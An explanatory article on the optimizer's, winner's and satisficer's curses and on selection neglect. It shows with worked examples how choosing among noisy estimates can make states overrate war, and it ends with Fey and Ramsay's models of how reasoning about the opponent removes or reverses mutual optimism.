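# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse as sources of optimism about fighting

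## Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse are statistical effects that explain why a chosen option, or a prize won against competitors, often turns out worse than expected. The optimizer's curse arises when one agent estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The winner's curse arises when several rivals estimate the value of the same prize and the one with the highest estimate tends to win it. Both effects can occur even when nobody is careless or vain. Three petroleum engineers described the winner's curse in 1971, and economists have studied it in auctions since. The optimizer's curse got its name in 2006, decades after people had noticed the effect. Both may be relevant to conflict, because a state, a person or an AI agent that decides to fight has usually compared uncertain estimates and chosen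 the option that looked best.

### One agent and its own options

Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The *Optimizer’s curse* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reprints their simplest example. An agent faces three options that are all worth exactly zero, but it doesn't know this. Its estimate of each option equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero, so the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average before the agent chooses. The estimate noise, written σ, is the standard deviation of the errors (roughly, their typical size), and it equals one in this example.

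A face-value chooser is an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate, without adjusting any of the estimates first. If one round produces estimates of −0.7, 0.1 and 1.3, the agent picks the third option, expects 1.3 and gets zero. Over many rounds, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is always worth zero. The expected disappointment, defined as the average of estimated value minus true value for the chosen option, is therefore 0.85.

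Three unbiased estimates can still produce a biased forecast. Each option's estimate averages zero across all rounds, as it should. But the agent acts on an estimate only when it beats the other two, and in most of those rounds its error is positive. Most of the negative errors belong to options the agent turned down.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains this disappointment as regression to the mean. When a project looks unusually profitable, it is usually partly because the project is good and partly because whoever measured it happened to overestimate it. A second, independent estimate would probably be lower. Regression works in the other direction too, so a project that looks terrible is probably less terrible than it looks. But managers reject those projects, so they never see them do better than expected.

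None of this depends on bell curves, or on the options being equally good. A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), gives a very short proof. Call the truly best option *m*, and call the option with the highest estimate *k*. Write μ for true values and *v* for estimates. Then:

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because vₖ is the highest estimate, so replacing it with vₘ subtracts the same amount or less. The second holds because *m* is the best option, so μₘ is at least as large as μₖ. The right-hand end is the error, with its sign flipped, of a fixed option whose estimate is unbiased, so it averages zero. The left-hand end is the true value minus the estimate for the option the agent chose. It is never larger than the right-hand end, so it averages zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option.

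The size of the disappointment depends partly on the number of options, since a longer list gives more chances for a very lucky error. If all the options are truly equal, the highest estimate is too high on average by 0.56σ with two options, 0.85σ with three, 1.54σ with ten, 2.04σ with thirty and 2.51σ with a hundred. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, an economics textbook chapter, gives a figure of 4.86σ for a million options. According to the same chapter, the highest estimate is too high unless every error is negative. With five estimates, the highest is too high 97 percent of the time, and with ten, 99.9 percent.

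But the expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from ten options to twenty adds only about a third of σ, whereas doubling σ doubles the disappointment. An agent with three options and a σ of two should expect a bigger disappointment (about 1.7) than an agent with ten options and a σ of one.

Disappointment is greatest when the options are all worth the same. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly, a distance Δ apart, while keeping σ at one. The disappointment figures they first published for this case were too low because of a faulty simulation. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones, some of which are below.

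| Gap between neighboring true values (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the best option is far ahead of the others, it would have come top with or without a lucky error, so coming top is only weak evidence of luck. When the options are close, which one comes top depends mostly on the errors. The overestimate shrinks slowly as the gap Δ between neighboring options grows. With a gap of one standard deviation, the agent picks correctly almost three times in four and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. An agent making a decision also cannot infer Δ from its own estimates, because noise spreads them further apart than the true values.

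Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the "curse" lies in the over-optimistic estimate and not in bad decisions, so the choice itself may be perfectly good. In the three-option example, the agent expects too much from its pick but loses nothing by choosing it, since the other two options were also worth zero.

Choosing the highest estimate can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) invented an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors (the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die) and range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead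 of the certain 50 in the first box.

Gelman had approached the effect differently in a 2007 paper on decision trees with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. In their setup, an agent will face one of several situations, and in each it will take whichever of two actions has the higher estimated payoff. The agent values the whole tree by averaging over the situations. Averaging normally cancels random errors, but here the agent has kept the higher estimate in every situation, so the remaining errors are biased upward. If the two actions have equal true payoffs in every situation and their estimates are equally noisy, the tree's estimated value is 0.56σ too high on average, however many situations it covers.

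The idea is much older than its name. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits Keith Brown with observing in 1974 that a firm which considers many investment projects and adopts a few will tend to earn less than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the full set. Harrison and March named this shortfall "postdecision surprise" in 1984 and showed that it will occur in any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Smith and Winkler built on this work and added a Bayesian method for lowering the estimates before choosing.

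Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of finance officers at large American firms, in which 80 percent thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. About 37 percent attributed this to intent and 36 percent to inexperience. Selection would make the adopted projects disappoint even if every forecaster were honest and experienced. The survey can't show how much selection contributed, and the respondents may have been right about their colleagues.

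### Several rivals and one prize

The winner's curse came out of the oil business. AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved*, an article in a petroleum geologists' magazine, tells the story largely as one of the engineers, Ed Capen, remembered it. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining bought virtually everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. The purchases left the company short of money for a couple of years, and management asked the research department for help. Before the next sale, everyone knew the bids had to come down, but they lowered them separately, and Atlantic bought nothing. The geologists had cut their estimates of the odds of finding oil, the geophysicists had reduced their estimates of the size of the targets, and Bill Campbell in the research department had already taken off another 30 percent or so.

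Campbell and Bob Clapp then simulated the bidding process with 20,000 trials, and Capen took over Campbell's part of the work in 1965. In 1971 the three published "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", where the term "winner's curse" first appeared.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that the oil under a tract is worth about the same to whichever company pumps it. Economists call such a prize a common value. Even if every company's estimate of it is unbiased, some estimates will be far too high and others far too low, because nobody can see the oil. Companies with high estimates make high bids, so the lease tends to go to the company whose experts overestimated the most. The winner's curse is the loss suffered by a bidder who wins this way without having allowed for it. Kagel and Levin (2001) summarize it as "you win, you lose money, and you curse" in *Common Value Auctions and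 the Winner's Curse*.

The company tends to win the oil tracts it overvalued and lose the ones it undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on but too high on average for those it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* found, using a formal model, that this holds well beyond oil and gas leases.

Kagel and Levin use a version of the problem with very clean arithmetic. Each bidder's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*e* and +*e*. With *n* bidders, the highest of the errors averages

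e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The *n* errors are like points dropped at random on a line of length 2*e*. They cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 2*e*/(*n* + 1). The highest error lies one piece below the top of the line, so on average it equals *e* − 2*e*/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to the formula.

Suppose a tract is worth 100 and *e* is 10. With four bidders, the highest error averages 6, so the top estimate averages 106. If every company bids its estimate, the winner loses 6 on average. With seven bidders, the highest error averages 7.5. If every company instead bids 5 below its estimate, the winner still loses an average of 1 with four bidders and 2.5 with seven.

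A bidder has to take off the full 6 or 7.5 to break even, and more to make a profit. Kagel and Levin put the extra amount at about 2*e*/(*n* + 1) when all bidders reason correctly, which brings the total reduction to roughly *e* for any number of bidders.

Thaler explains that a crowded auction gives a company a reason to bid higher, since it must beat more rivals, and a reason to bid lower, since winning against more rivals means that it has probably overestimated by more. Capen and his co-authors noted that a company that wins a tract against two or three others may feel fine about it, but they thought one that wins against 50 should feel "ill."

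The engineers thought that the whole oil industry suffered from the winner's curse. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. Thaler also reports a study of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, in which Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. About 62 percent of the leases were dry, and only 22 percent made a profit.

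But the size of the loss depends on the accounting. That study discounted future income at 12.5 percent a year. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau reanalyzed the same sales using a real discount rate of 5 percent, among other changes, and concluded that the companies had made money. Even so, they calculated that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids by the same proportion, if their rivals' bids had stayed the same. Texaco would have earned the most by cutting each bid to 15 percent of its actual amount.

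That looks like a winner's curse, though other explanations are possible. Kagel and Levin note that average profits in the early sales were negative on tracts that drew seven or more bidders, while most tracts drew fewer than six bids. Companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected, then lost money where more turned up. A more cynical explanation is that companies talked about a curse to get competitors to bid less. Capen's recollections lend this some support. He recalls that the head of research at Atlantic, seeing why his staff wanted to publish, called it "legalized collusion." Such arguments are hard to settle from sales records, which led economists to turn to laboratory auctions.

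Writers also use the term "winner's curse" in different ways. Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use it for the gap between a naive estimate and what the prize is worth on average to whoever wins it, even when the bidders know about the gap and suffer no loss.

The two curses follow the same arithmetic. If errors are normally distributed, the highest error among three equally good options or three equally noisy bidders is 0.85σ on average. In the optimizer's curse, one agent picks among *n* options of its own, with or without rivals. In the winner's curse, *n* is the number of bidders, and the rivals' estimates help decide who wins. A company with one unbiased estimate of a single tract has no options to choose among, but it can still suffer the winner's curse because it gets the tract only if the other companies' estimates led them to bid less.

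To correct for the optimizer's curse, an agent choosing among its own options needs to know how noisy its estimates are and how much the true values vary. A bidder correcting for the winner's curse also needs to know how many rivals it has and how they turn their estimates into bids. A company that picks the most promising of fifty tracts and then outbids six competitors for it is subject to both curses.

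## The view that selection alone makes a planner overrate fighting

A planner that fights only when its estimate of a war looks good enough would be disappointed, on average, by the wars it starts. This would happen even if the planner were free of vanity, wishful thinking and flattering advisers, which people tend to blame when a war disappoints the government that started it. It would also happen if the planner had only one possible war to consider.

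### One war and one settlement

Suppose an agent can either fight a war or accept a settlement. It knows exactly what the settlement is worth but has only an estimate of what the war would bring. The war's payoff is easiest to measure relative to the settlement, so a payoff of zero means fighting turns out exactly as well as settling would have.

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent faces many crises, and the true payoff of war varies across them, following a normal distribution with mean *m* = −1 and standard deviation τ = 1. This distribution is the prior, or what the agent could reasonably believe about a war before estimating its value. War is usually worse than the settlement, but it is better in about 16 percent of crises. In each crisis, the agent's staff produce an unbiased estimate of war's payoff, with noise σ = 1.

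A planner that takes its estimates at face value fights whenever the estimated value of fighting is above zero, which happens in 24 percent of crises. In those crises it expects an average value of +0.83 but gets −0.08, so it overestimates the value of fighting by about 0.92 (the figures are rounded).

In a thousand crises, the agent fights about 240 wars, of which about 108 turn out better than the settlement and 132 worse. It also settles in 51 crises where fighting would have turned out better. Together, the wars it fights leave it slightly worse off than if it had always settled.

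In the 760 crises where the agent settles, the staff underestimate the value of war by 0.29 on average, which exactly offsets the larger overestimate in the other 240. But those 760 wars, like the projects that Rasmusen's managers reject, never happen, so nobody observes the underestimates. A historian who studied only the wars that were fought would find that leaders kept expecting a gain and getting a small loss, and might well blame arrogance.

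In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) defines this curse as the overvaluation that occurs when an agent chooses any uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. (To "satisfice" is to accept something good enough instead of looking for the best.) In the war example, the threshold is the value of the settlement. Marks considers this the most general of the three curses because it requires neither rival bidders nor a long list of options.

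For any values of *m*, τ and σ, the average overestimate in the wars the agent fights is

σ²/√(τ² + σ²) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

Estimates differ between crises partly because the wars really differ (τ) and partly because of noise (σ). Together these give the estimates a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), which is 1.41 in the example. The letter *z* is the distance from the prior mean to the settlement, measured in those standard deviations, which here is 1/1.41, or 0.71.

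Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so 1 − Φ(z) is the share of crises in which the agent fights. φ(z) is the height of the curve at *z*. Dividing φ(z) by 1 − Φ(z) gives how far above the prior mean the estimates that clear the threshold lie on average, in standard deviations. Here that is 1.30 standard deviations, or 1.30 × 1.41 = 1.83. The prior mean is −1, so the estimates that lead to war average −1 + 1.83 = +0.83, which is the value the agent expects.

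Part of that 1.83 is real and part is error, in proportion to their variances, τ² and σ². The error's share is therefore σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is one half in the example. The wars the agent fights are better than the average war by 0.92, and the agent overestimates them by another 0.92. Multiplying the error's share by the average height above the prior mean gives the formula.

The next table keeps the same prior and changes only the noise.

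| Estimate noise (σ) | Crises in which the agent fights | Average payoff it expects | Average payoff it gets | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.47 | −0.51 | 1.97 |

With a noise of 2, the agent fights about twice as often as it would with perfect information. It also expects the most from its wars when its information about them is worst.

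The overestimate also grows as the average war gets worse, because it takes a larger upward error to make such a war look attractive. If the prior mean is −2 and the noise is 1, the agent fights in only 8 percent of crises, but in those it expects +0.64 on average and gets −0.68.

This argument assumes that the planner takes its estimates at face value. A planner that knew the prior could lower each estimate before choosing, and its wars would then turn out, on average, as well as it expected. So selection makes a planner overrate fighting only if the planner fails to correct for it. Anyone who thinks selection explains the optimism without wishful thinking still has to explain why an intelligent planner wouldn't make this correction.

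It may not occur to people to correct for selection. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in the journal Psychological Science, reports four studies in which students and managers chose among uncertain alternatives. They were too optimistic about the ones they chose, and more so when the true values were close together, when there was more uncertainty and when there were more alternatives. Selection predicts all of these results. The theory also implies that people overestimate an alternative before they choose it, whereas someone justifying a decision would start to inflate its value afterwards. But the studies did not involve decisions about war, and a general staff has more time and statistical expertise than a student in an experiment.

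### Rational agents who start from different beliefs

The economist Eric Van den Steen (2004) gives a different answer in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, where the agents are fully rational given their own beliefs. They have differing priors, meaning that they start from different beliefs and not just different information. Each agent chooses the action it thinks most likely to succeed, so it is more likely to choose an action whose chances it overestimated than one whose chances it underestimated.

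Suppose a general is comparing several plans, and the general's belief about each plan's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The general's colleagues form their beliefs independently over the same range, so on average they give any particular plan a 50 percent chance. If there is only one plan, the general gives it 50 percent on average too. With two plans, the general picks the more promising one and gives it 67 percent on average. With three plans the figure is 75 percent, and with nine it is 90 percent. The colleagues still give the chosen plan 50 percent on average. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

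The general becomes more optimistic relative to everyone else when there are more plans to choose from, and also when people disagree more about the plans. If all the beliefs lay between 40 and 60 percent, the general would rate the best of nine plans at only 58 percent on average.

The general has no reason to correct for any of this. If the colleagues' doubts came from information the general lacked, those doubts would be evidence, and a rational general would revise the 90 percent downwards. But when the doubts come from differing priors, each of them thinks the others started from the wrong beliefs and are overoptimistic.

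Whether the general is overoptimistic depends on how closely the beliefs match the facts. If the nine plans have equal chances of success and the beliefs differ for no good reason, the chosen plan will succeed half the time and the general will be badly disappointed. If the general is a better judge than the colleagues, the 90 percent estimate may be about right. By this argument, people should expect others to be overoptimistic about the actions they have chosen, but they can't use it to identify which of them is mistaken.

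The same mechanism may explain why agents learn so little from failure. An agent that gave its plan a 90 percent chance of success will tend to blame bad luck when the plan fails, while an outsider who gave it 50 percent will more readily blame the plan. In the 2004 paper, agents attribute their successes to their own choice of action and their failures to outside factors, and they are disproportionately likely to believe that they will outperform others. These patterns follow from agents reasoning correctly from their initial beliefs, though psychologists might call them self-serving. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* (2002) argues that such biases hinder learning.

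Better intelligence doesn't necessarily help. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* (Van den Steen 2010) shows that rational agents also tend to overestimate how precise their estimates are. An agent combining several pieces of information gives the most weight to those it thinks are most precise, and these tend to be the ones whose precision it overrates.

In an invented example, an agent receives two intelligence reports, each with a precision of 1 (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). The agent thinks the first has a precision of 1.5 and the second 0.5, which is right on average. It therefore gives the first report three quarters of the weight and believes the combined estimate has a precision of 2, but the actual precision is 1.6. According to Van den Steen, this overestimate tends to grow as the agent collects more data. Such an agent would underestimate the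 noise in its estimate of a war and would correct the estimate too little, even if it knew about selection.

The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that people have different priors. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, notes that theories of this type usually don't specify how people come to have their priors, so they can't be used to predict how overoptimism varies with circumstances. Jehiel's own model is meant to explain where the mistaken beliefs come from.

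### Learning only from the wars that happened

Jehiel, also an economist, studied investors who learn from other people's projects. They each get an overall impression of how promising a new project looks, but they don't know how impressions relate to profits. So they look up past projects that give them the same impression, calculate the average return, and invest if it is higher than the cost. This method would work perfectly if the records covered every project anyone had considered. But the records cover only projects that somebody carried out, and the investors don't allow for that, an error Jehiel calls selection neglect.

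The model concerns business and not war, but its leading example is easy to recast. Suppose half of all possible wars would go well and be worth 100 to the government that starts them, and the other half would go badly and be worth nothing. The settlement is worth 60. A war that would go well gives a government either a good or a medium impression, with equal probability. A war that would go badly gives a bad or a medium impression, again with equal probability. (The payoffs are invented, and the probabilities are Jehiel's.)

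A medium impression leaves the odds even, so the war is worth 50 on average and the government should settle. A government that knew this would fight only after getting a good impression, which would happen in a quarter of crises.

Now suppose that a government that doesn't know the odds studies past wars started by governments that did. All of those wars went well. But governments can form different impressions of the same war, and half of these wars look only medium to this one. Because every medium-looking war in the record succeeded, it concludes that such wars are worth 100 and fights the next one.

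As more governments learn this way, they start some bad wars, which makes the record less misleading but still inaccurate. When every government fights on a good or medium impression, the record contains all the wars that would go well and half of those that would go badly. The medium-looking wars in it succeeded two times out of three, so they seem to be worth 67. This is still more than the 60 from settling, so the governments keep fighting. They now go to war in three quarters of all crises instead of one quarter, and they get 10 less on average from each medium-looking war than they would from settling.

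If the settlement were worth 70, governments would fight in three quarters of the medium-looking cases and settle in the rest. The record would then make a medium-looking war seem worth exactly 70, so they would have no reason to fight more or less often.

The bias persists because every war in the record looked promising enough to the government that started it, as well as moderately promising to the reader. The war the reader is now considering has only the reader's impression in its favor.

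The bias gets worse when other decision-makers are more careful. Cautious investors carry out only excellent projects, so their record makes mediocre-looking projects seem much better than they are. In Jehiel's model, adding rational investors makes the others invest even more recklessly. If the same is true of war, the most misleading lessons would come from a period in which governments fought only with very good reason. Jehiel also sketches a version with successive generations of entrepreneurs, in which enthusiasm can rise and fall in cycles for this reason. This is one way good judgment in one period could cause bad judgment in the next, though it doesn't amount to a theory of history.

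Jehiel's result requires higher signals to be more typical of projects with higher returns. Without this property, investors can invest too little, as one of Jehiel's examples shows. The result also requires different investors to get different impressions of the same project. If everyone got the same impression, the bias would disappear, because every war that looked moderately promising to the reader would have looked the same to the government that fought it. For the same reason, a government could avoid the bias by comparing its own past wars with the estimates it made before each of them, but few governments fight enough wars to do this.

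The record of wars also differs from a record of businesses in that every war has a defender, who usually didn't choose the war for its good prospects. A reader who studied how wars went for both sides would get a gloomier picture than one who studied only the attackers. Knowing how each old war ended may also make it hard for the reader to judge how promising it looked at the time. On the other hand, failures may be underrepresented in what people study, and Jehiel expects this would add to the optimism.

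In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2022) tested the idea in experiments. Participants relied heavily on data from past investments, failed to allow for how those investments had been selected, and were too optimistic as a result. Earlier experiments that Jehiel cites also found selection neglect when the selection wasn't obvious or was hard to adjust for. Both conditions would probably hold for someone reading military history, because it doesn't cover wars that never happened.

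### When noise leads to more war, and when it leads to less

One objection is that the argument also applies to peace. Selection inflates the estimate of whichever option the agent chooses, including a settlement. This effect was absent from the first example because the agent was assumed to know exactly what the settlement was worth. The value of a real settlement is also uncertain, because the other side may cheat or the terms may turn out worse than they looked.

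Suppose the estimate of the settlement also has a noise of 1, and everything else in the first example stays the same. The agent now overestimates the settlement by 0.27 on average when it settles, and the war by 0.69 on average when it fights. Both choices turn out worse than expected on average, so a government's disappointment is no evidence that selection favors war in particular. The overestimate is larger for war in this example because war is usually the worse option, so it takes a larger error to make it look better than settling.

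This extra uncertainty about the settlement makes the agent fight more often, in 28 percent of crises instead of 24, because noise in either estimate makes it easier for fighting, usually the worse option, to look better. In the wars it fights, the agent has also underestimated the settlement by 0.69 on average, so it overestimates the advantage of fighting by about 1.38 in total.

If war is usually the better option, noise has the opposite effect on how often the agent fights. The next table again uses a settlement of known value, with τ and σ both equal to 1, and changes only the prior mean.

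| Average payoff of war relative to the settlement | Crises in which war is truly better | Crises in which a face-value chooser fights | Overestimate of the wars it fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 24% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.56 |
| +1 | 84% | 76% | 0.29 |

In every row the agent overestimates the wars it fights, but it fights too often only in the first. In the last row it settles too often, because a chance error in its estimate sometimes makes a war worth fighting look worse than settling. An agent can therefore be too optimistic about the wars it fights and still fight too few.

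*Fortune Favours the Bold* finds something similar in a simulation of many states competing for resources. When states attack only if they have an overwhelming advantage in power, the unbiased ones avoid many conflicts they would probably win. Overconfident states attack more often, which is partly why they come to predominate. The unbiased states miss these opportunities because the rule is cautious, not because they select among noisy estimates, and a war a state would win can still be worse for it than a settlement. But the simulation shows that unbiased judgment can produce too little fighting, at least for a state that wants to grow.

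Overrating war and going to war can also occur separately for other reasons. *Uncertainty, Overconfidence, and War* models war as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. In this model, overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, although overconfident leaders are more likely to start one.

Selection causes extra wars in the simple example only if the agent takes its estimates more or less at face value and the average war is worse for it than the settlement. The second condition is plausible in many disputes. War destroys lives and property, so the two sides usually have less to divide between them afterwards. At least one side is therefore worse off than it would have been under a settlement that divided everything. Whether both sides are worse off depends on the terms each can get. If a strong state can get most of what it wants without fighting, its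 average war is probably worse than settling, and noisy estimates will make it fight too often. A state whose only alternative is surrender may be better off fighting in most cases, and the same noise will sometimes make it give in when it shouldn't.

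## The view that reasoning about the opponent removes or reverses the bias

A planner that takes its own estimate of a war at face value doesn't consider why the enemy is also willing to fight. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that a rational leader would consider this, and that doing so can remove or reverse the leader's optimism.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey is the best-known advocate of an old explanation of war, which holds that wars start because of mutual optimism. Optimism is mutual when both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. Suppose two countries are disputing a prize worth 1. Each country has its own estimate *p* of its chance of winning a war, a cost *c* of fighting, and a share *r* that it would get from a settlement. A country is optimistic if *p* − *c* > *r*.

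An optimistic country doesn't have to think it will probably win. If it would get only a fifth of the prize by settling, it may prefer a war that it thinks it has a one in three chance of winning. But the two countries' shares in a settlement add up to 1 and war is costly, so both can be optimistic only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1. At least one of them must then be overestimating its chances.

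### When both sides have to agree to fight

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) illustrate the problem with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, a tie is worth nothing, and each player pays a cost of less than 1/6. If either refuses, nobody gains or loses anything.

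Suppose Alice thinks only about her own die. A 4 beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so it is worth +1/6 on average before the cost, which is just enough to make playing look worthwhile. A 3 is worth −1/6. She therefore plays with a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob reasons the same way, they play in a quarter of all rounds. In those rounds, each expects to gain 0.5 on average before the cost but gains zero on average, because the other player has also rolled a 4 or more.

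This is much like the winner's curse in an oil auction. Alice gets to play when Bob likes his number, which suggests that hers is worth less than she thought.

A rational Alice allows for this. She knows that even a naive Bob won't play with a 3 or less, so with a 4 she can only tie or lose, and she refuses. Bob refuses with a 4 for the same reason. Then a 5 can only tie or lose, so neither plays with a 5. That leaves the sixes, which can only tie with each other, and a tie isn't worth the cost of playing, so they never play.

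Fey and Ramsay proved that war disappears in the same way from any crisis that meets certain conditions:

- War happens only if both countries stand firm, and either country can always have the settlement instead.
- Fighting costs both countries more than settling does.
- The countries start from the same beliefs (a common prior) and differ only because they have different information.
- War is public, meaning that both countries know when they are about to fight.
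- The settlement can depend on the facts, including facts that only one side knows, but not on which side backed down.

The proof is short. Take all the situations in which the two countries would fight. Both of them chose war in each of these, so on average across them p₁ − c₁ is at least r₁, and p₂ − c₂ is at least r₂. Adding the two gives

p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂.

Both countries are now averaging over the same situations with the same prior, so their chances of winning must add up to 1. The settlement shares also add up to 1. That leaves 0 ≥ c₁ + c₂, which is impossible because war is costly. So war cannot occur in equilibrium, where neither country could do better by changing only its own strategy.

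Less formally, Fey and Ramsay say that if two countries knew they were about to fight and had a hotline, at least one would want to call with an offer the other would accept.

The theorem still holds if leaders ignore some of what they could know. For example, a leader might recognize an approaching victory but never notice the signs of an approaching defeat, and this alone wouldn't produce a war by consent. Fey and Ramsay require only that leaders never rule out the truth and that their errors follow a pattern they call nestedness, in which any two sets of situations that a leader might consider possible either have nothing in common or fit one inside the other.

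One of their examples shows how war can return without this pattern. (The costs and the settlement here are invented.) Suppose two countries might fight in any of three situations. Country 1 would win in the first, which has probability 3/7, and lose in the other two, which each have probability 2/7. Country 2 can't tell the three apart, so it correctly puts its own chances of winning at 4/7.

Country 1 recognizes the winning situation when it occurs. In either of the losing situations, it rules out the other losing one but overlooks that it would know if it were going to win. It therefore puts its chances of winning at 3/5 when it is certain to lose. With a settlement of half each and a cost of 0.05, both countries prefer war. If country 1 knew less, and considered all three situations possible when in one of the losing ones, it would put its chances there at only 3/7 and would refuse to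 fight.

Fey and Ramsay show that errors of this kind are mathematically equivalent to differing priors, so rational agents like Van den Steen's can also both choose war.

Real contests that need both sides' consent are rare, but naval battles in the age of sail came close, because an admiral could often avoid one by sailing away. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, used them to test the theory of mutual optimism. Under the theory, visible strength shouldn't predict who won when either admiral could have left, because the visibly weaker one would stay only if he had private reasons for confidence. It should predict who won when only one could have left. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted Lindsey's abstract in a 2019 post titled *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles*.

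Admirals fought avoidable battles, which is some evidence against the idea that rational opponents never do. But sailing away was not a settlement in Fey and Ramsay's sense, because an admiral who left might abandon a convoy or ruin his career, and the enemy might gain little from his leaving.

### When either side can attack

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) studies crises in which either side can start a war without the other's agreement. If the enemy is going to attack, there will be a war whatever the leader decides. The leader's choice makes a difference only if the enemy is not going to attack, so a rational leader should estimate the odds of winning on that assumption.

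An invented variation on the dice game, in which either player can force the other to play, shows how much this matters. As before, Alice and Bob start by playing with a 4 or more. If Alice rolls a 3, she can reason that Bob will force a contest anyway if he has a 4 or more, so her choice matters only if he has a 1, 2 or 3. A 3 never loses to those numbers, so she should force the contest. Bob reasons the same way and also forces a contest with a 3. Alice's choice then matters only if he has a 1 or 2, so she should force the contest with a 2 as well. In the end only players with a 1 hold back, and the two play in 35 rounds out of 36, whereas with the same dice and information they never played when both had to consent.

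The naive players also stop being too optimistic. If Alice forces a contest whenever she has a 4 or more, she plays against every number Bob might have, so her average gain is 0.5, as she expects. Her mistake is being too timid with a 2 or a 3.

In Fey and Ramsay's own examples, two countries can each be type A, B or C. The types are equally likely, and each country knows only its own. A settlement would give each country half of the prize.

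The first example involves a new weapon such as poison gas. Type A can attack with it, type B can defend against it, and type C can do neither. The table gives each type's chance of winning.

| Type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | If the enemy isn't attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

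Types A and B both initially put their chances of winning at 17/30, or about 0.57, so both are optimistic if the cost of war is below 1/15. But in the only equilibrium, only type A attacks, so a country's choice matters only when its enemy is a B or a C. Leaving out type A enemies removes an even match for type A. Its remaining chances are 0.3 and 0.9, which average 0.6, so it attacks. Type B loses the only match that favored it. Its chances fall to 0.5, and it prefers to settle because war is costly.

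Two B countries therefore settle, even though each at first expected to do better by fighting. An A and a C go to war, although the C was pessimistic from the start. War occurs in five of the nine possible pairings, and in two of those five only one side was optimistic. Type B does better in its wars than it first expected, because it fights only when an A attacks it, and it wins 70 percent of those wars.

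In the second example, type C has a weakness that the other two types can exploit, and A and B are otherwise evenly matched.

| Type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | If the enemy isn't attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose war reduces each country's payoff by between 0.05 and 0.15. Even types A and B, with an average chance of winning of 0.55, now expect less than 0.5 from fighting, so every type is pessimistic. Yet there is an equilibrium in which A and B attack. In it, an enemy that isn't attacking must be a C. Types A and B therefore revise their chances from 0.55 to 0.65, which makes attacking worthwhile, while type C revises its chances to 0.5 and holds back. Peace lasts only when both countries are Cs, so war occurs in eight cases out of nine.

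There is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. If no type is expected to attack, A and B learn nothing about the enemy's type from its restraint, so they keep their estimate of 0.55, which is too low to justify a war. With a cost of 0.1, for instance, every type would get 0.5 in this equilibrium, while in the warlike one A and B get 0.45 on average and C gets 0.33. Everyone is better off with peace, but a country that expects the warlike behavior has good reason to join in. The countries couldn't learn which equilibrium they were in from better intelligence about the average military balance, because the equilibrium depends on what each expects the other to do.

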